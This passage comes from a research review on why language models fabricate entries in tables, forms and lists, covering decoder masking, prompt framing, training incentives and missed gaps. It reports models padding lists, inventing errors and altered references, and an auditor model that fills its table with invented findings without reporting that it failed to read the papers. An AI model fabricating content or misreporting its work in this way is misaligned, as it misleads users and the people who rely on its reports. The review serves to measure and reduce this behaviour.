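Other entries had no basis in the document. Ministral 3 14B correctly listed a patient's three medications, then added a contrast agent and a sedative to reach five, marking each "(if applicable)". When the minimum number of entries was not enforced, about 63% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind and about 30% were inventions. Checking that each entry occurs in the source would have missed nearly half of the padding.

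Barali and Paudel tested only lists in which each entry is a single piece of text. A model could invent more when it pads a table, because after borrowing a name for a row, such as "Leeds depot", it still has to fill the other columns.

### Error reports and reference lists

A stated count has a similar effect when a model looks for errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested six models on 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven marked errors. One prompt gave an error count that was two too high, and another gave one that was two too low. The models had to report each error on a numbered line and finish with a total.

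The error counts stated in the two prompts differed by four. The totals from two GPT and two Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7 on average, so these models mostly repeated the count in the prompt. The totals from two Gemini models differed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so the smaller difference isn't clear evidence of better judgement.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one of them when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five unsupported ones, four of which were nonexistent spaces before punctuation. A low count can also make a model leave out rows. On another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when given no count and two when given a low count.

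Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, studied a stricter form. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The prompt required the volume, issue and page numbers, and included the instruction "All fields must be filled in". Researchers in these areas publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the journal-only rule excluded many obvious choices.

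The table shows what the models returned, as a share of each column's 250 references. The last row is the remainder and may include references with small mistakes.

| Reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
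| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The 8.0% comes from Niimi's count of 20 invented papers, although another table in the study lists 8.8%. The increase in invented papers is statistically significant only for Gemini.

In one altered reference, the model moved a paper from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up the volume and page numbers. Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with false references, but the share of references with neither problem suggests a better result. For GPT-5.2, references that openly broke the rule fell by about 62 percentage points, while altered and invented ones together rose by about 9. An increase in references with neither problem made up most of the difference.

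The study doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a set number of entries either. Niimi always asked for ten and always told the model to fill every field, and suitable journal articles evidently existed for many of the topics.

Barali and Paudel tested the effect of reasoning more directly. With an unenforced minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 43% to 47% of its lists without reasoning and 81% to 83% with it. In nearly nine out of ten padded outputs, the reasoning text included a statement that the document had too few items. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose much less, from 61.8% without reasoning to 66.1% with it, so the effect varies by model.

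### The planted-error audit

A model that audits documents has to decide how many findings to report. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on this task. They planted three errors in each of 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelling, a word that reversed a claim (such as "fragile" for "robust"), and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They scored the model on 60 of the papers.

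| Test | Papers | Planted errors found | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| Small batches | 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Large batches | 48, in six batches of 8 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1% to 7% |

The first two rates are too uncertain to rank. In the large batches, the model found almost nothing and reported errors it had invented, including "telepathic squirrel", "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake". None of these phrases appears in any of the papers. The model presented its findings in exactly the requested table format, with page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons. It never reported that it had failed to process the papers.

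In one case the model came close, reporting "disco dance" in the place where a paper contained the planted phrase "volcano dance". Parekh and colleagues think the model had seen part of the context and reconstructed the rest.

The test's main weakness is that the model received links to the papers instead of their text. It may have had too much to read, or it may have failed to open the links and filled the table anyway. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which happened.

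The batch sizes make overload a less convincing explanation. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one extra paper per batch is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.8%. If all six large batches shared one conversation, the accumulated text could have contributed to the fall. Otherwise, failed retrieval seems the more likely cause. A repeat test should give the model the same eight papers twice, once as links and once as pasted text.

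The audit also doesn't show that the table caused the inventions, because Parekh and colleagues didn't compare the table format with a prose report. Every paper contained planted errors, so an empty table was never the correct result. Adding some papers without planted errors would test whether the model can return an empty table, but this needs care because published papers have errors of their own. In the single supply chain paper, the model missed all three planted errors and reported six others, and nobody checked whether those six were real.

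### Tables filled from memory

Some table requests come with no source document, so the model has to fill the table from what it learned in training. Researchers call this a closed-book task. The model can choose which rows to include and when to stop.

*Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2024) introduced WikiTabGen, an early benchmark built from 100 Wikipedia tables. The benchmark identifies each row by one or more key columns, such as the year and name of a competition. When GPT-4 wrote whole tables at once, 62.5% of its rows matched a real row on average, but it produced only 40.6% of the rows it should have, so missing rows were a bigger problem than unmatched ones.

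Asking GPT-4 for the keys first and the other columns later produced longer lists, which contained more of the real rows but also a larger share of unmatched ones. GPT-4 produced 55.8% of the real rows this way, and 55.6% of the rows it listed matched real ones. These models are now old. The matching was also strict, so an unmatched row could be a real one with a differently written name.

Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *RelationalFactQA*, with 696 questions and nine models. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored just under 25% on a measure of how many complete rows it got right. They also asked for a table of US counties. The results were nearly perfect when the table had only county and state columns. When they added a column for area, the model returned 51 of the 3,246 expected rows, and three of the 51 paired a county with the wrong state. In this case, the wider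 table mainly made the model stop early.

Adding columns can also cause errors in a column that the model had filled correctly. GPT-4.1 listed the surnames of Italy's 23 players at the 2016 European football championship perfectly when asked for nothing else. When the request had 53 columns, its score for the surnames fell to about half. The score combines missing and wrong names, so it doesn't show how many players the model invented.

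Closed-book rows are hard to classify because a false belief and pressure from the template can produce the same entry. A model might name a non-existent county because it learned something wrong or because it had another row to fill. Satriani and colleagues give an example of telling the two causes apart for a single cell. In one table, the model gave the area of Maricopa County as 8,500 square miles. When asked about that county alone, it correctly answered 9,224, so it made the error in the table despite having the right information.

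A tester can apply the same check to rows by asking separately whether each unmatched county exists. A tester can also request lists about made-up subjects, which have no correct entries. When Ivgi and colleagues replaced the subjects of 100 list questions with made-up names, the share of invented answers was about 15% for the smallest models and over 30% for larger ones.

Satriani and colleagues also gave the model an explicit way to stop. After each non-empty answer, they told it to list more values if there were any and otherwise return an empty JSON object. The repeated requests may also suggest that more rows exist, and the researchers didn't measure which effect was stronger.

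### How to score rows

A test has to check what the rows contain as well as count them, because a table can have the correct number of rows even when the rows are wrong. When Yang told the models the true number of errors, a score based only on the count rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for the corrections rose by 0.04. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

A better method matches the rows first:

1. Choose a key that identifies each record, such as the supplier's name, and list the true keys.
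2. Ignore differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, punctuation or "Ltd".
3. Match each true record to at most one row. A second row for the same record is a duplicate.
4. Count true records without a row as missing.
5. Count the remaining rows as extra, leaving out blank rows and agreed placeholders. Note whether each extra name occurs in the source.
6. Score the other columns only in matched rows.

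Suppose a second model fills the supplier table with Kettering Paper, Kettering Paper Ltd and Calder Vale Paper. Both it and the original bad table contain two faulty rows, but the faults differ:

| Table | Rows | Matched | Missing | Duplicate | Extra, name in the note | Extra, name not in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bad table | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Leeds depot) | 1 (Calder Vale Paper) |
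| Second table | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (Calder Vale Paper) |

The second table has as many rows as the note has suppliers, so it would pass a simple count even though it leaves out Dunmore and Orrell's.

Precision and recall also apply to rows. The original table has 60% precision, because three of its five rows match, and 100% recall. The second has 33% for both. These two figures don't separate duplicates from invented rows, so a report should give the counts as well.

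The choice of key affects the results. If the key combines a competition's name and year, a real competition with the wrong year counts as one missing row and one extra row. A misspelled supplier name can cause the same double error. A person should therefore check near matches before counting them as inventions. Records split across two rows also need a separate label, because some models in Barali and Paudel's test split one quotation into two entries.

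Automatic matching is more reliable when it labels a record true than when it labels one invented. When Barali and Paudel compared their program's labels with their own, 98% of its "true" labels were correct, but only 69% of its "invented" labels were. A tester who wants to report a rate of invented rows should hand-check a sample of the rows labeled invented.

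## Whether the decoder, the prompt or the training is to blame

Suppose the supplier table comes back with £13.95 for Orrell's, who gave no price. The decoding software may have blocked the honest answer. The request for a table may have made a price more likely, even though nothing blocked a blank. During training, the model may have earned more reward for complete forms than for honest ones. Or the model may have failed to detect that the price was missing. These causes can combine, but a tester can look for each one by changing a single thing:

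| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Switch enforcement of the schema on and off | More inventions with enforcement on |
| Prompt | Ask for prose or for a form, without enforcement | More inventions in the form |
| Training | Train copies of one model on different examples | More inventions from the copy that saw only full forms |
| Failure to notice the gap | Add a note to the source saying what is missing | Fewer inventions with the note |

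The training test needs a model whose weights the tester can change, so most of the evidence on training is indirect.

### How the decoder can remove an honest answer

Constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities before the software picks each token. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the rule, which in simpler notation is:

`q(token) = p(token) / α` if the schema allows the token, and `q(token) = 0` if it doesn't

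Here `p` is the model's probability for the token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and `q` is the probability after the software has masked the forbidden tokens. The divisor `α`, which Reddy and colleagues call the feasible mass, is the sum of `p` over all the allowed tokens.

A hypothetical model has to report how people reacted to a post with no visible replies. For simplicity, each answer is one token. The schema doesn't allow "no data".

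| Answer | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| no data | 0.90 | 0 |
| mixed | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| positive | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The three remaining answers have a total probability of 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.10, and dividing by this total makes each of them ten times as likely. "Mixed" is still twice as likely as "negative", but a model that would have abstained nine times in ten now never does. If it always picks the most likely token, the software will record "mixed" every time. A developer who sees only the masked probabilities will also think the model is 60% confident in "mixed", when the model gave it a probability of 6%.

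Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each token as `log(1/α)`. This is 0 when the schema allows everything the model might write, and 2.3 in the example above (using natural logarithms). The distortions add up over the whole output, including its punctuation. In one example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object containing the answer. The model would normally start with a word such as "Ok", so the opening brace has almost no probability. Under constrained decoding it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a free draft first and then filled in the JSON with the draft in view, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

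Masking can also distort the model's probabilities, because the software checks only whether the output is valid so far. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a format that allows 17 strings: 00000 and any five binary digits starting with 1. If the model gives every string the same probability, each valid one should come up 1 time in 17. Instead, 00000 comes up half the time, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the software permits only more zeros.

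The same effect could produce a strange error in a form. Suppose the supplier table's stock column allows only "in stock", "sold out" and "no longer made". For Dunmore, the model gives 0.90 to "no data", 0.06 to "in stock", 0.03 to "sold out" and 0.01 to "no longer made". If each word is a token, the first word "no" has a probability of 0.91, and the software allows it because "no longer made" also starts with it. The next word has to be "longer". So 91% of the time, the table will list Dunmore's paper as no longer made, although the model gave that answer the lowest probability.

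In all these cases, the decoder makes a real difference only if the model was likely to give an honest answer without it. If the model gave "no data" a probability of 0.02, forbidding that answer would change very little. So if the decoder is the main cause, allowing "no data" should bring the honest blanks back.

### When the escape value is legal but unused

Usman tested this by running five open-weight models on the posts without replies, with software enforcing the schema. One version of the schema had no escape values, while the other let the model enter "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and the level of controversy, and null for the themes and the representative reaction. Usman counted an output as an invention if it gave a concrete sentiment, theme or reaction. Each cell in the table covers 40 outputs.

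| Model | Inventions without escape values | Inventions with escape values | Escape used for sentiment, themes or reaction | Escape used for controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 100% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

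In a typical output that used the escape value, the model labelled the sentiment "positive", listed three themes, invented a quoted reaction, and then marked the controversy as having insufficient evidence.

The decoder didn't cause these models to fill in entries they should have left blank. But the test couldn't have shown much of an effect from the decoder, because the same five models had made up reactions in most or all of their prose answers. They resemble the model that gives "no data" a probability of 0.02. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models often abstained when they could, but Usman didn't run them with enforced decoding.

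Usman argues that the models detected the escape value but avoided it where using it would have left them without an answer. The evidence for that is thin. All 12 uses came from two models, with nine from Qwen2.5 7B. A post's text and like count may also suggest a mood more readily than a level of controversy, so sentiment may have been easier for the models to guess. Testing a schema that asks only about controversy would help to settle this. If the models still used the escape value when it left the whole form without an answer, Usman's explanation would be wrong.

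GPT-5.5's invented entries have a different cause. Usman asked for the schema only in the prompt and no software enforced it, so the model could have answered in prose, as Haiku did.

Enforcement does cause inventions in other situations. It made padding much more common in Barali and Paudel's lists when a document had too few items. If the sentiment field were required and had no escape value, enforcement would also block refusals like Haiku's, so any complete record would have to contain a made-up sentiment.

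Enforcement can also lead a model to fill a field with placeholder text. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy on maths problems fell by about 59 percentage points when software enforced an XML format. The model's outputs were much shorter and had placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," where the answer belonged. This didn't happen with enforced JSON, and the older GPT-5 Nano got 86.7% of the problems right with the same XML prompt and enforcement. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Nano for enforced JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

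### What asking for a format does to accuracy

Most research on the prompt measures whether a requested format makes a model worse at solving problems. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study, compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML and found that models reasoned less accurately in the structured formats. Stricter restrictions usually reduced accuracy further. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers, JSON sometimes improved accuracy.

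Part of the drop in performance came from the order of the fields. On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. When models answered in free text first and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as in free text alone.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on three sets of reasoning problems in four formats, for 72 combinations, and ran each with and without enforcement. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 combinations. In 36 of these, it fell even when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other three it fell only with enforcement. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy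 by another 1.6.

Letting the model solve the problem before it formatted the answer recovered most of the loss. Having the model write a free answer and reformat it in a second step significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. Letting it first reason in a hidden scratchpad improved 43 but worsened 11. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 Nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt only asked for a format.

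Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, disagrees that structure itself is the problem. Fan argues that a format harms a model only when the task already takes nearly all its capacity. To test this, Fan used a long JSON schema and a control prompt that asked for the same sections in ordinary prose. On hard maths problems, the models got these shares right:

| Model | Free reasoning | Same sections in prose | Long JSON schema |
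|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from nearly half its JSON answers hitting the limit on output length and breaking off. With four times the limit, Haiku got 84.0% right in JSON. GPT-4o mini's answers never hit the limit, and raising the limit hardly helped.

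Haiku lost 36 points here but nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. The size of the form probably explains most of the difference, because Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer. When Fan tried a similarly short schema, Haiku did slightly better than with free reasoning. Sonnet's immunity is less certain than it appears in the table, because when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet got only 60% and 63% right, down from 93% in the matching earlier run. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. That is possible, but a real format effect would also cause a loss only with the long schema.

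Fan also cites *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025), in which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in JSON, XML and YAML, using several wordings of the system prompt. They report no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Those 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, the format had a significant effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy on one task from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on another from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 comparisons. But a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the format made no difference. On a test about running computer systems, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, which Yuan and colleagues count as no effect.

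### Why lost accuracy doesn't explain invented entries

All these studies use problems that have an answer, and none measures what a model does when the correct entry is a blank. A model could therefore do well on all of them and still invent a price for Orrell's. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, lost no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON, but it filled blank fields in Zhang and colleagues' insurance example.

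Fan's explanation also doesn't fit GPT-5.5. Entering "insufficient_evidence" takes no more capacity than entering "mixed", and the task requires little reasoning. Usman also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to high, so the model could work on the question before filling in the form. A similar remedy restored accuracy on maths problems, but here it prevented no inventions.

The evidence that the prompt causes inventions comes from Usman's main comparison, which involved no enforcement. GPT-5.5 invented reactions when the form had required fields but not when it had escape values, although both forms were JSON. Its answers changed because the prompt described a form with no place for missing data.

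In Barali and Paudel's lists, a minimum length in the prompt had a similar effect on open-weight models, even when it wasn't enforced. But for Gemma 4 e4B and Mistral 7B, asking for JSON mattered more than the lack of escape values, so the part of the prompt that matters varies by model.

### What training may have taught the model

The prompt can only have this effect on a model that tends to comply with it. Usman argues that developers train models to treat following a schema as a hard rule and abstaining as a soft preference. When the two conflict, the model follows the schema unless the developer has trained it for that conflict. This is consistent with the behavior of GPT-5.5, which kept inventing reactions even when instructed not to infer sentiment.

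Usman had no access to the training data, so the argument is an inference from behaviour. It is also hard to disprove, because the hard rule can explain a model that fills in the form, and the exception for models with special training can explain one that refuses.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general theory of why training might discourage blanks. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability `p` of being right earns `p` points on average and a blank earns zero, so a guess is better than a blank whenever it has any chance of being right. They describe a Model A that admits when it is unsure and a Model B that is otherwise the same but always guesses. Model B will score higher, and developers who tune their models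 to such tests will end up with something like it.

Penalising wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses `c` points, a guess scores `p − c(1 − p)` on average, which is positive only when `p` is greater than `c/(1 + c)`. With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the average score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong; with a three-point penalty, the answer must be more than 75% likely to be right.

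*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. One is IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, including those about format. The same review argues that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident.

Kalai and colleagues give an example that resembles a form with one field. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The prompt gave a format for the date but didn't say how to answer if the model didn't know it. The researchers didn't ask the question without the format, so we can't tell from this example whether the format contributed to the wrong answers.

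The exam argument needs some adjusting for forms, because it concerns questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, whereas the correct entry for Orrell's price is a blank. If the grader accepts null there, a guess scores no points. What the model learns then depends on how often a blank is the correct entry for the fields it can't fill.

Suppose a model gets one point for each correct entry, including a correct null. Among the training fields where it finds no clear value, 5% are blank, and it would guess the rest correctly 30% of the time. Entering null then scores 0.05 points on average, and guessing scores 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29. If half of these fields are blank, null scores 0.5 and guessing scores 0.15. So training with a grader that scores blanks fairly can still make a model guess if blanks are rare in the training forms.

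OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That assumes the output format lets them abstain, which an enforced form may not.

*AbstentionBench* offers more direct evidence that training affects abstention. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), it found that further training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. This supports the idea that training for correct answers can make a model less likely to abstain, but the benchmark doesn't test how such training affects whether models leave fields blank.

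### What the Claude models add

Usman's main evidence for blaming training is that three Claude models behaved differently on the posts without replies. When the fields were required, Sonnet usually invented reactions, while Haiku and Opus mostly refused. Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so resistance doesn't simply grow with size. Usman concludes that Anthropic trained this resistance into some models and not others.

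The first half of that reasoning is sound, at least for these three models, but the second half goes further than the evidence. The models differ in age and size as well as in training, and outsiders can't tell which of these differences matters, so ruling out size doesn't leave training as the only explanation.

The results also suggest that Haiku and Sonnet differ in more than their response to forms. Sonnet made up reactions in nearly all its prose answers too, so it didn't need a schema to invent them. It may treat a post's text and like count as enough evidence for a summary of the replies. Haiku often invented reactions when the form had escape values, which a model with a firm rule against invention wouldn't do. The form without escape values may have made the missing evidence more obvious, but Usman didn't test this.

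None of the three models invented anything on the support tickets. If training explains their behaviour, it produced a narrower habit than leaving a field blank whenever the information is missing.

A better test would compare versions of one model. Schall and de Melo did this for accuracy in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Base models often did better with constrained decoding, while the instruction-trained versions often did worse on tasks that involve writing text. The decoder's effect therefore depends on training, which is another reason not to expect a single cause.

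To test whether training causes invention, a researcher could take an open-weight base model and train two copies on the same documents, except that one copy would see only forms with every field filled in, while the other would also see forms with correct nulls. Both would then fill in new forms containing fields that should be left blank. If the first copy invented more entries, training would be the cause, because nothing else differed. The size of the gap would also show how many examples of correct nulls a developer needs.

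### Whether the model notices that something is missing

A model can't report a gap it hasn't detected, and models are poor at detecting some gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to code. A short program could have done the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

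Three of the models were much better at spotting additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. At each step, the model finds relevant text by matching against "keys", numerical labels attached to the earlier tokens. Deleted text has no tokens, and so no keys to match. To test this, they marked each gap in the edited copy with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores. The table gives the average scores.

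| Model | Unmarked gaps | "Missing line" | Ten underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |

The "missing line" marker raised scores by 16 to 22 percentage points, or 41.9% on average relative to the scores without markers. That fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the mechanism.

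The models in that study are old, but the problem has persisted in at least one newer setting. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tests AI judges on clinical notes that omit a medical fact, with no complete version for comparison. In one example, a judge that assessed the whole note at once passed every version. A procedure that checked one fact at a time identified the missing fact, and a physician who reviewed the note blind agreed. In a separate study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to the AI judges.

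A failure to notice missing information could explain Sonnet's better results on the tickets, because the tickets include a statement that the transcript is missing, which works much like the markers in *AbsenceBench*. It could also explain some of the open-weight models' inventions in prose. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time.

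A failure to notice the gaps can't explain GPT-5.5's results, because it wrote about them in prose and even in the quote field of the ticket forms. Such a failure also can't explain most of the lists that Qwen3.5-9B padded after reasoning, because it had written in its reasoning that there were too few items.

A tester can check which kind of failure a model has by asking it, in a separate conversation, to list the fields that the source doesn't cover. If the list leaves out Orrell's price, the model probably missed the gap, and a note in the source may help. If the list includes the price but the model still enters £13.95 in the table, such a note is unlikely to be enough. The conversation has to be separate because listing the missing fields could change how the model fills in the table.

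## Why an instruction not to add information often fails

The office manager's prompt contains two instructions, "Fill in the table" and "Do not add information". The note supports only six of the fifteen cells, so a model can't follow both as written. It can either add information to fill the other nine cells or leave them blank, and the manager didn't specify a preference.

The ban is also less clear than it looks. It could mean any of these:

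- Don't write anything outside the table.
- Don't use facts from outside the note.
- Leave a cell blank if the note doesn't give its value.

If a model takes only the first meaning, it can invent a price for Orrell's without breaking the rule, but adding a useful note under the table about the missing price would break it. Developers often write instructions with that first meaning. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) found that roughly 31% of about 57,600 prompts from public Python code on GitHub contain at least one negative instruction. Most negative instructions set a limit, such as not adding text beyond the requested output. A language model labelled the prompts and sometimes mistook other restrictions for negative instructions, so the true share may be lower.

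The same collection suggests that few prompts settle such a conflict in advance. A prompt could do so with a conditional instruction, such as "If the note doesn't give a price, write 'not stated'". Basmov and colleagues divided the prompts into pieces, an average of 6.85 per prompt, and labelled 2.9% of the pieces as conditional instructions. That is about 0.2 per prompt, so at most one prompt in five contains a conditional instruction, and many of those will concern something other than missing data.

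The standard solution to some conflicts between instructions is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks them by source. The application developer's system message outranks the user's message, and both outrank text that the model retrieves with a tool. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests how well models respect this ranking. The ranking can't resolve the office manager's conflict, because both instructions are in the same message.

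### The same ban in prose and in a form

For the social media posts without visible replies, Usman told models not to infer sentiment and to say when reaction data was missing. When models answered in prose, these instructions cut the share of answers with an invented reaction from 39% to 4%.

On the form where every field was required, the same instruction changed nothing for four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 e4B and Gemma 4 26B). Phi-4 14B went from inventing a reaction every time to never inventing one. Claude Opus 4.8 refused this form with the instruction, but it had mostly refused it without the instruction too. The instruction helped one of the five models that had much room to improve.

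The contrast between 4% in prose and 100% in the form is only approximate, because the prose figures come from an earlier version of the task. Their starting rate of 39% is about half the average prose rate of 75% in Usman's main comparison, so the earlier version probably put less pressure on the models to invent entries, or tested a different mix of models. The form results come from only 10 trials per model, which is too few to rule out a modest effect on the four models whose rates didn't change, but Phi-4's change is much too large to be chance.

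GPT-5.5 is the most informative case. It already avoided adding information in prose without being told to, yet it still invented a reaction in every form when told not to add any. Explaining the rule more clearly would probably not have helped much.

Phi-4 followed the instruction not to add information by returning null in every field. The schema didn't allow null, so software that enforced it would have blocked the answer. Without the instruction, Phi-4 had invented reactions in 98% of forms that did allow null. The instruction therefore stopped the invention, which allowing null alone had not done. A natural next test would be to give Phi-4 both the instruction and a schema that allows null.

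Usman warns that one team often writes the prompt and another configures the format, so a company that adopts JSON output can lose the protection of its prompt without noticing. The results support that warning for some models. But a ban almost eliminated the invented quantities in Ali and colleagues' gene-insertion tasks, so bans can still be useful.

### How a ban on one word fails

A ban on a single word is simpler than a ban on adding information, so its effect inside the model is easier to study. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use one particular word and measured how that word's probability changed. The same model invented a reaction in every answer in Usman's main table.

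Rana used 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". One version of each prompt asked for exactly one English word. The other also banned the natural answer, for example with "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". The model answered each prompt with a ban 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

Semantic pressure is Rana's term for how strongly the model leans towards the forbidden word before any ban. It is the probability that the first word of the answer is the forbidden word when the prompt doesn't forbid it. In simplified notation:

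`P0 = sum over spellings of P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)`

The spellings include versions with and without capitals. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. If the model would answer "Paris" nine times in ten, the semantic pressure is 0.9.

Rana then fitted a curve that predicts how often the model breaks the ban:

`p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)`, where `σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))`

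At a pressure of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.674, which gives a probability of about 6%. At 0.9 it is −0.466, which gives about 39%. The table compares the curve with the actual results.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
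| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The ban did make the model use the word less often. In the last row, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without a ban, but used it 44% of the time with one. The curve shows averages, and results varied widely among prompts with the same pressure.

Rana compared how far the ban lowered the probability of the forbidden word in failures and in successes. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's top answer still contained the word. Among prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Across all levels of pressure, the reduction was 0.63 smaller in failures than in successes with similar pressure.

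Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition, because a prompt can only fail if the word remains likely. The definition also explains most of the average 0.41 increase in the word's probability under the ban in low-pressure failures, though Rana says it doesn't. A word that starts below 0.2 will rarely become the top choice unless its probability goes up. Still, there were 62 low-pressure failures, so a ban can clearly backfire.

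The difference between failures and successes appears late in the model's computation. Rana converted Qwen2.5-7B's internal state after each of its 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, into a probability for the forbidden word. That probability stayed near zero through layer 21, then rose quickly over the last six layers. In successes, the ban pushed it back down near the end, while in failures it kept rising.

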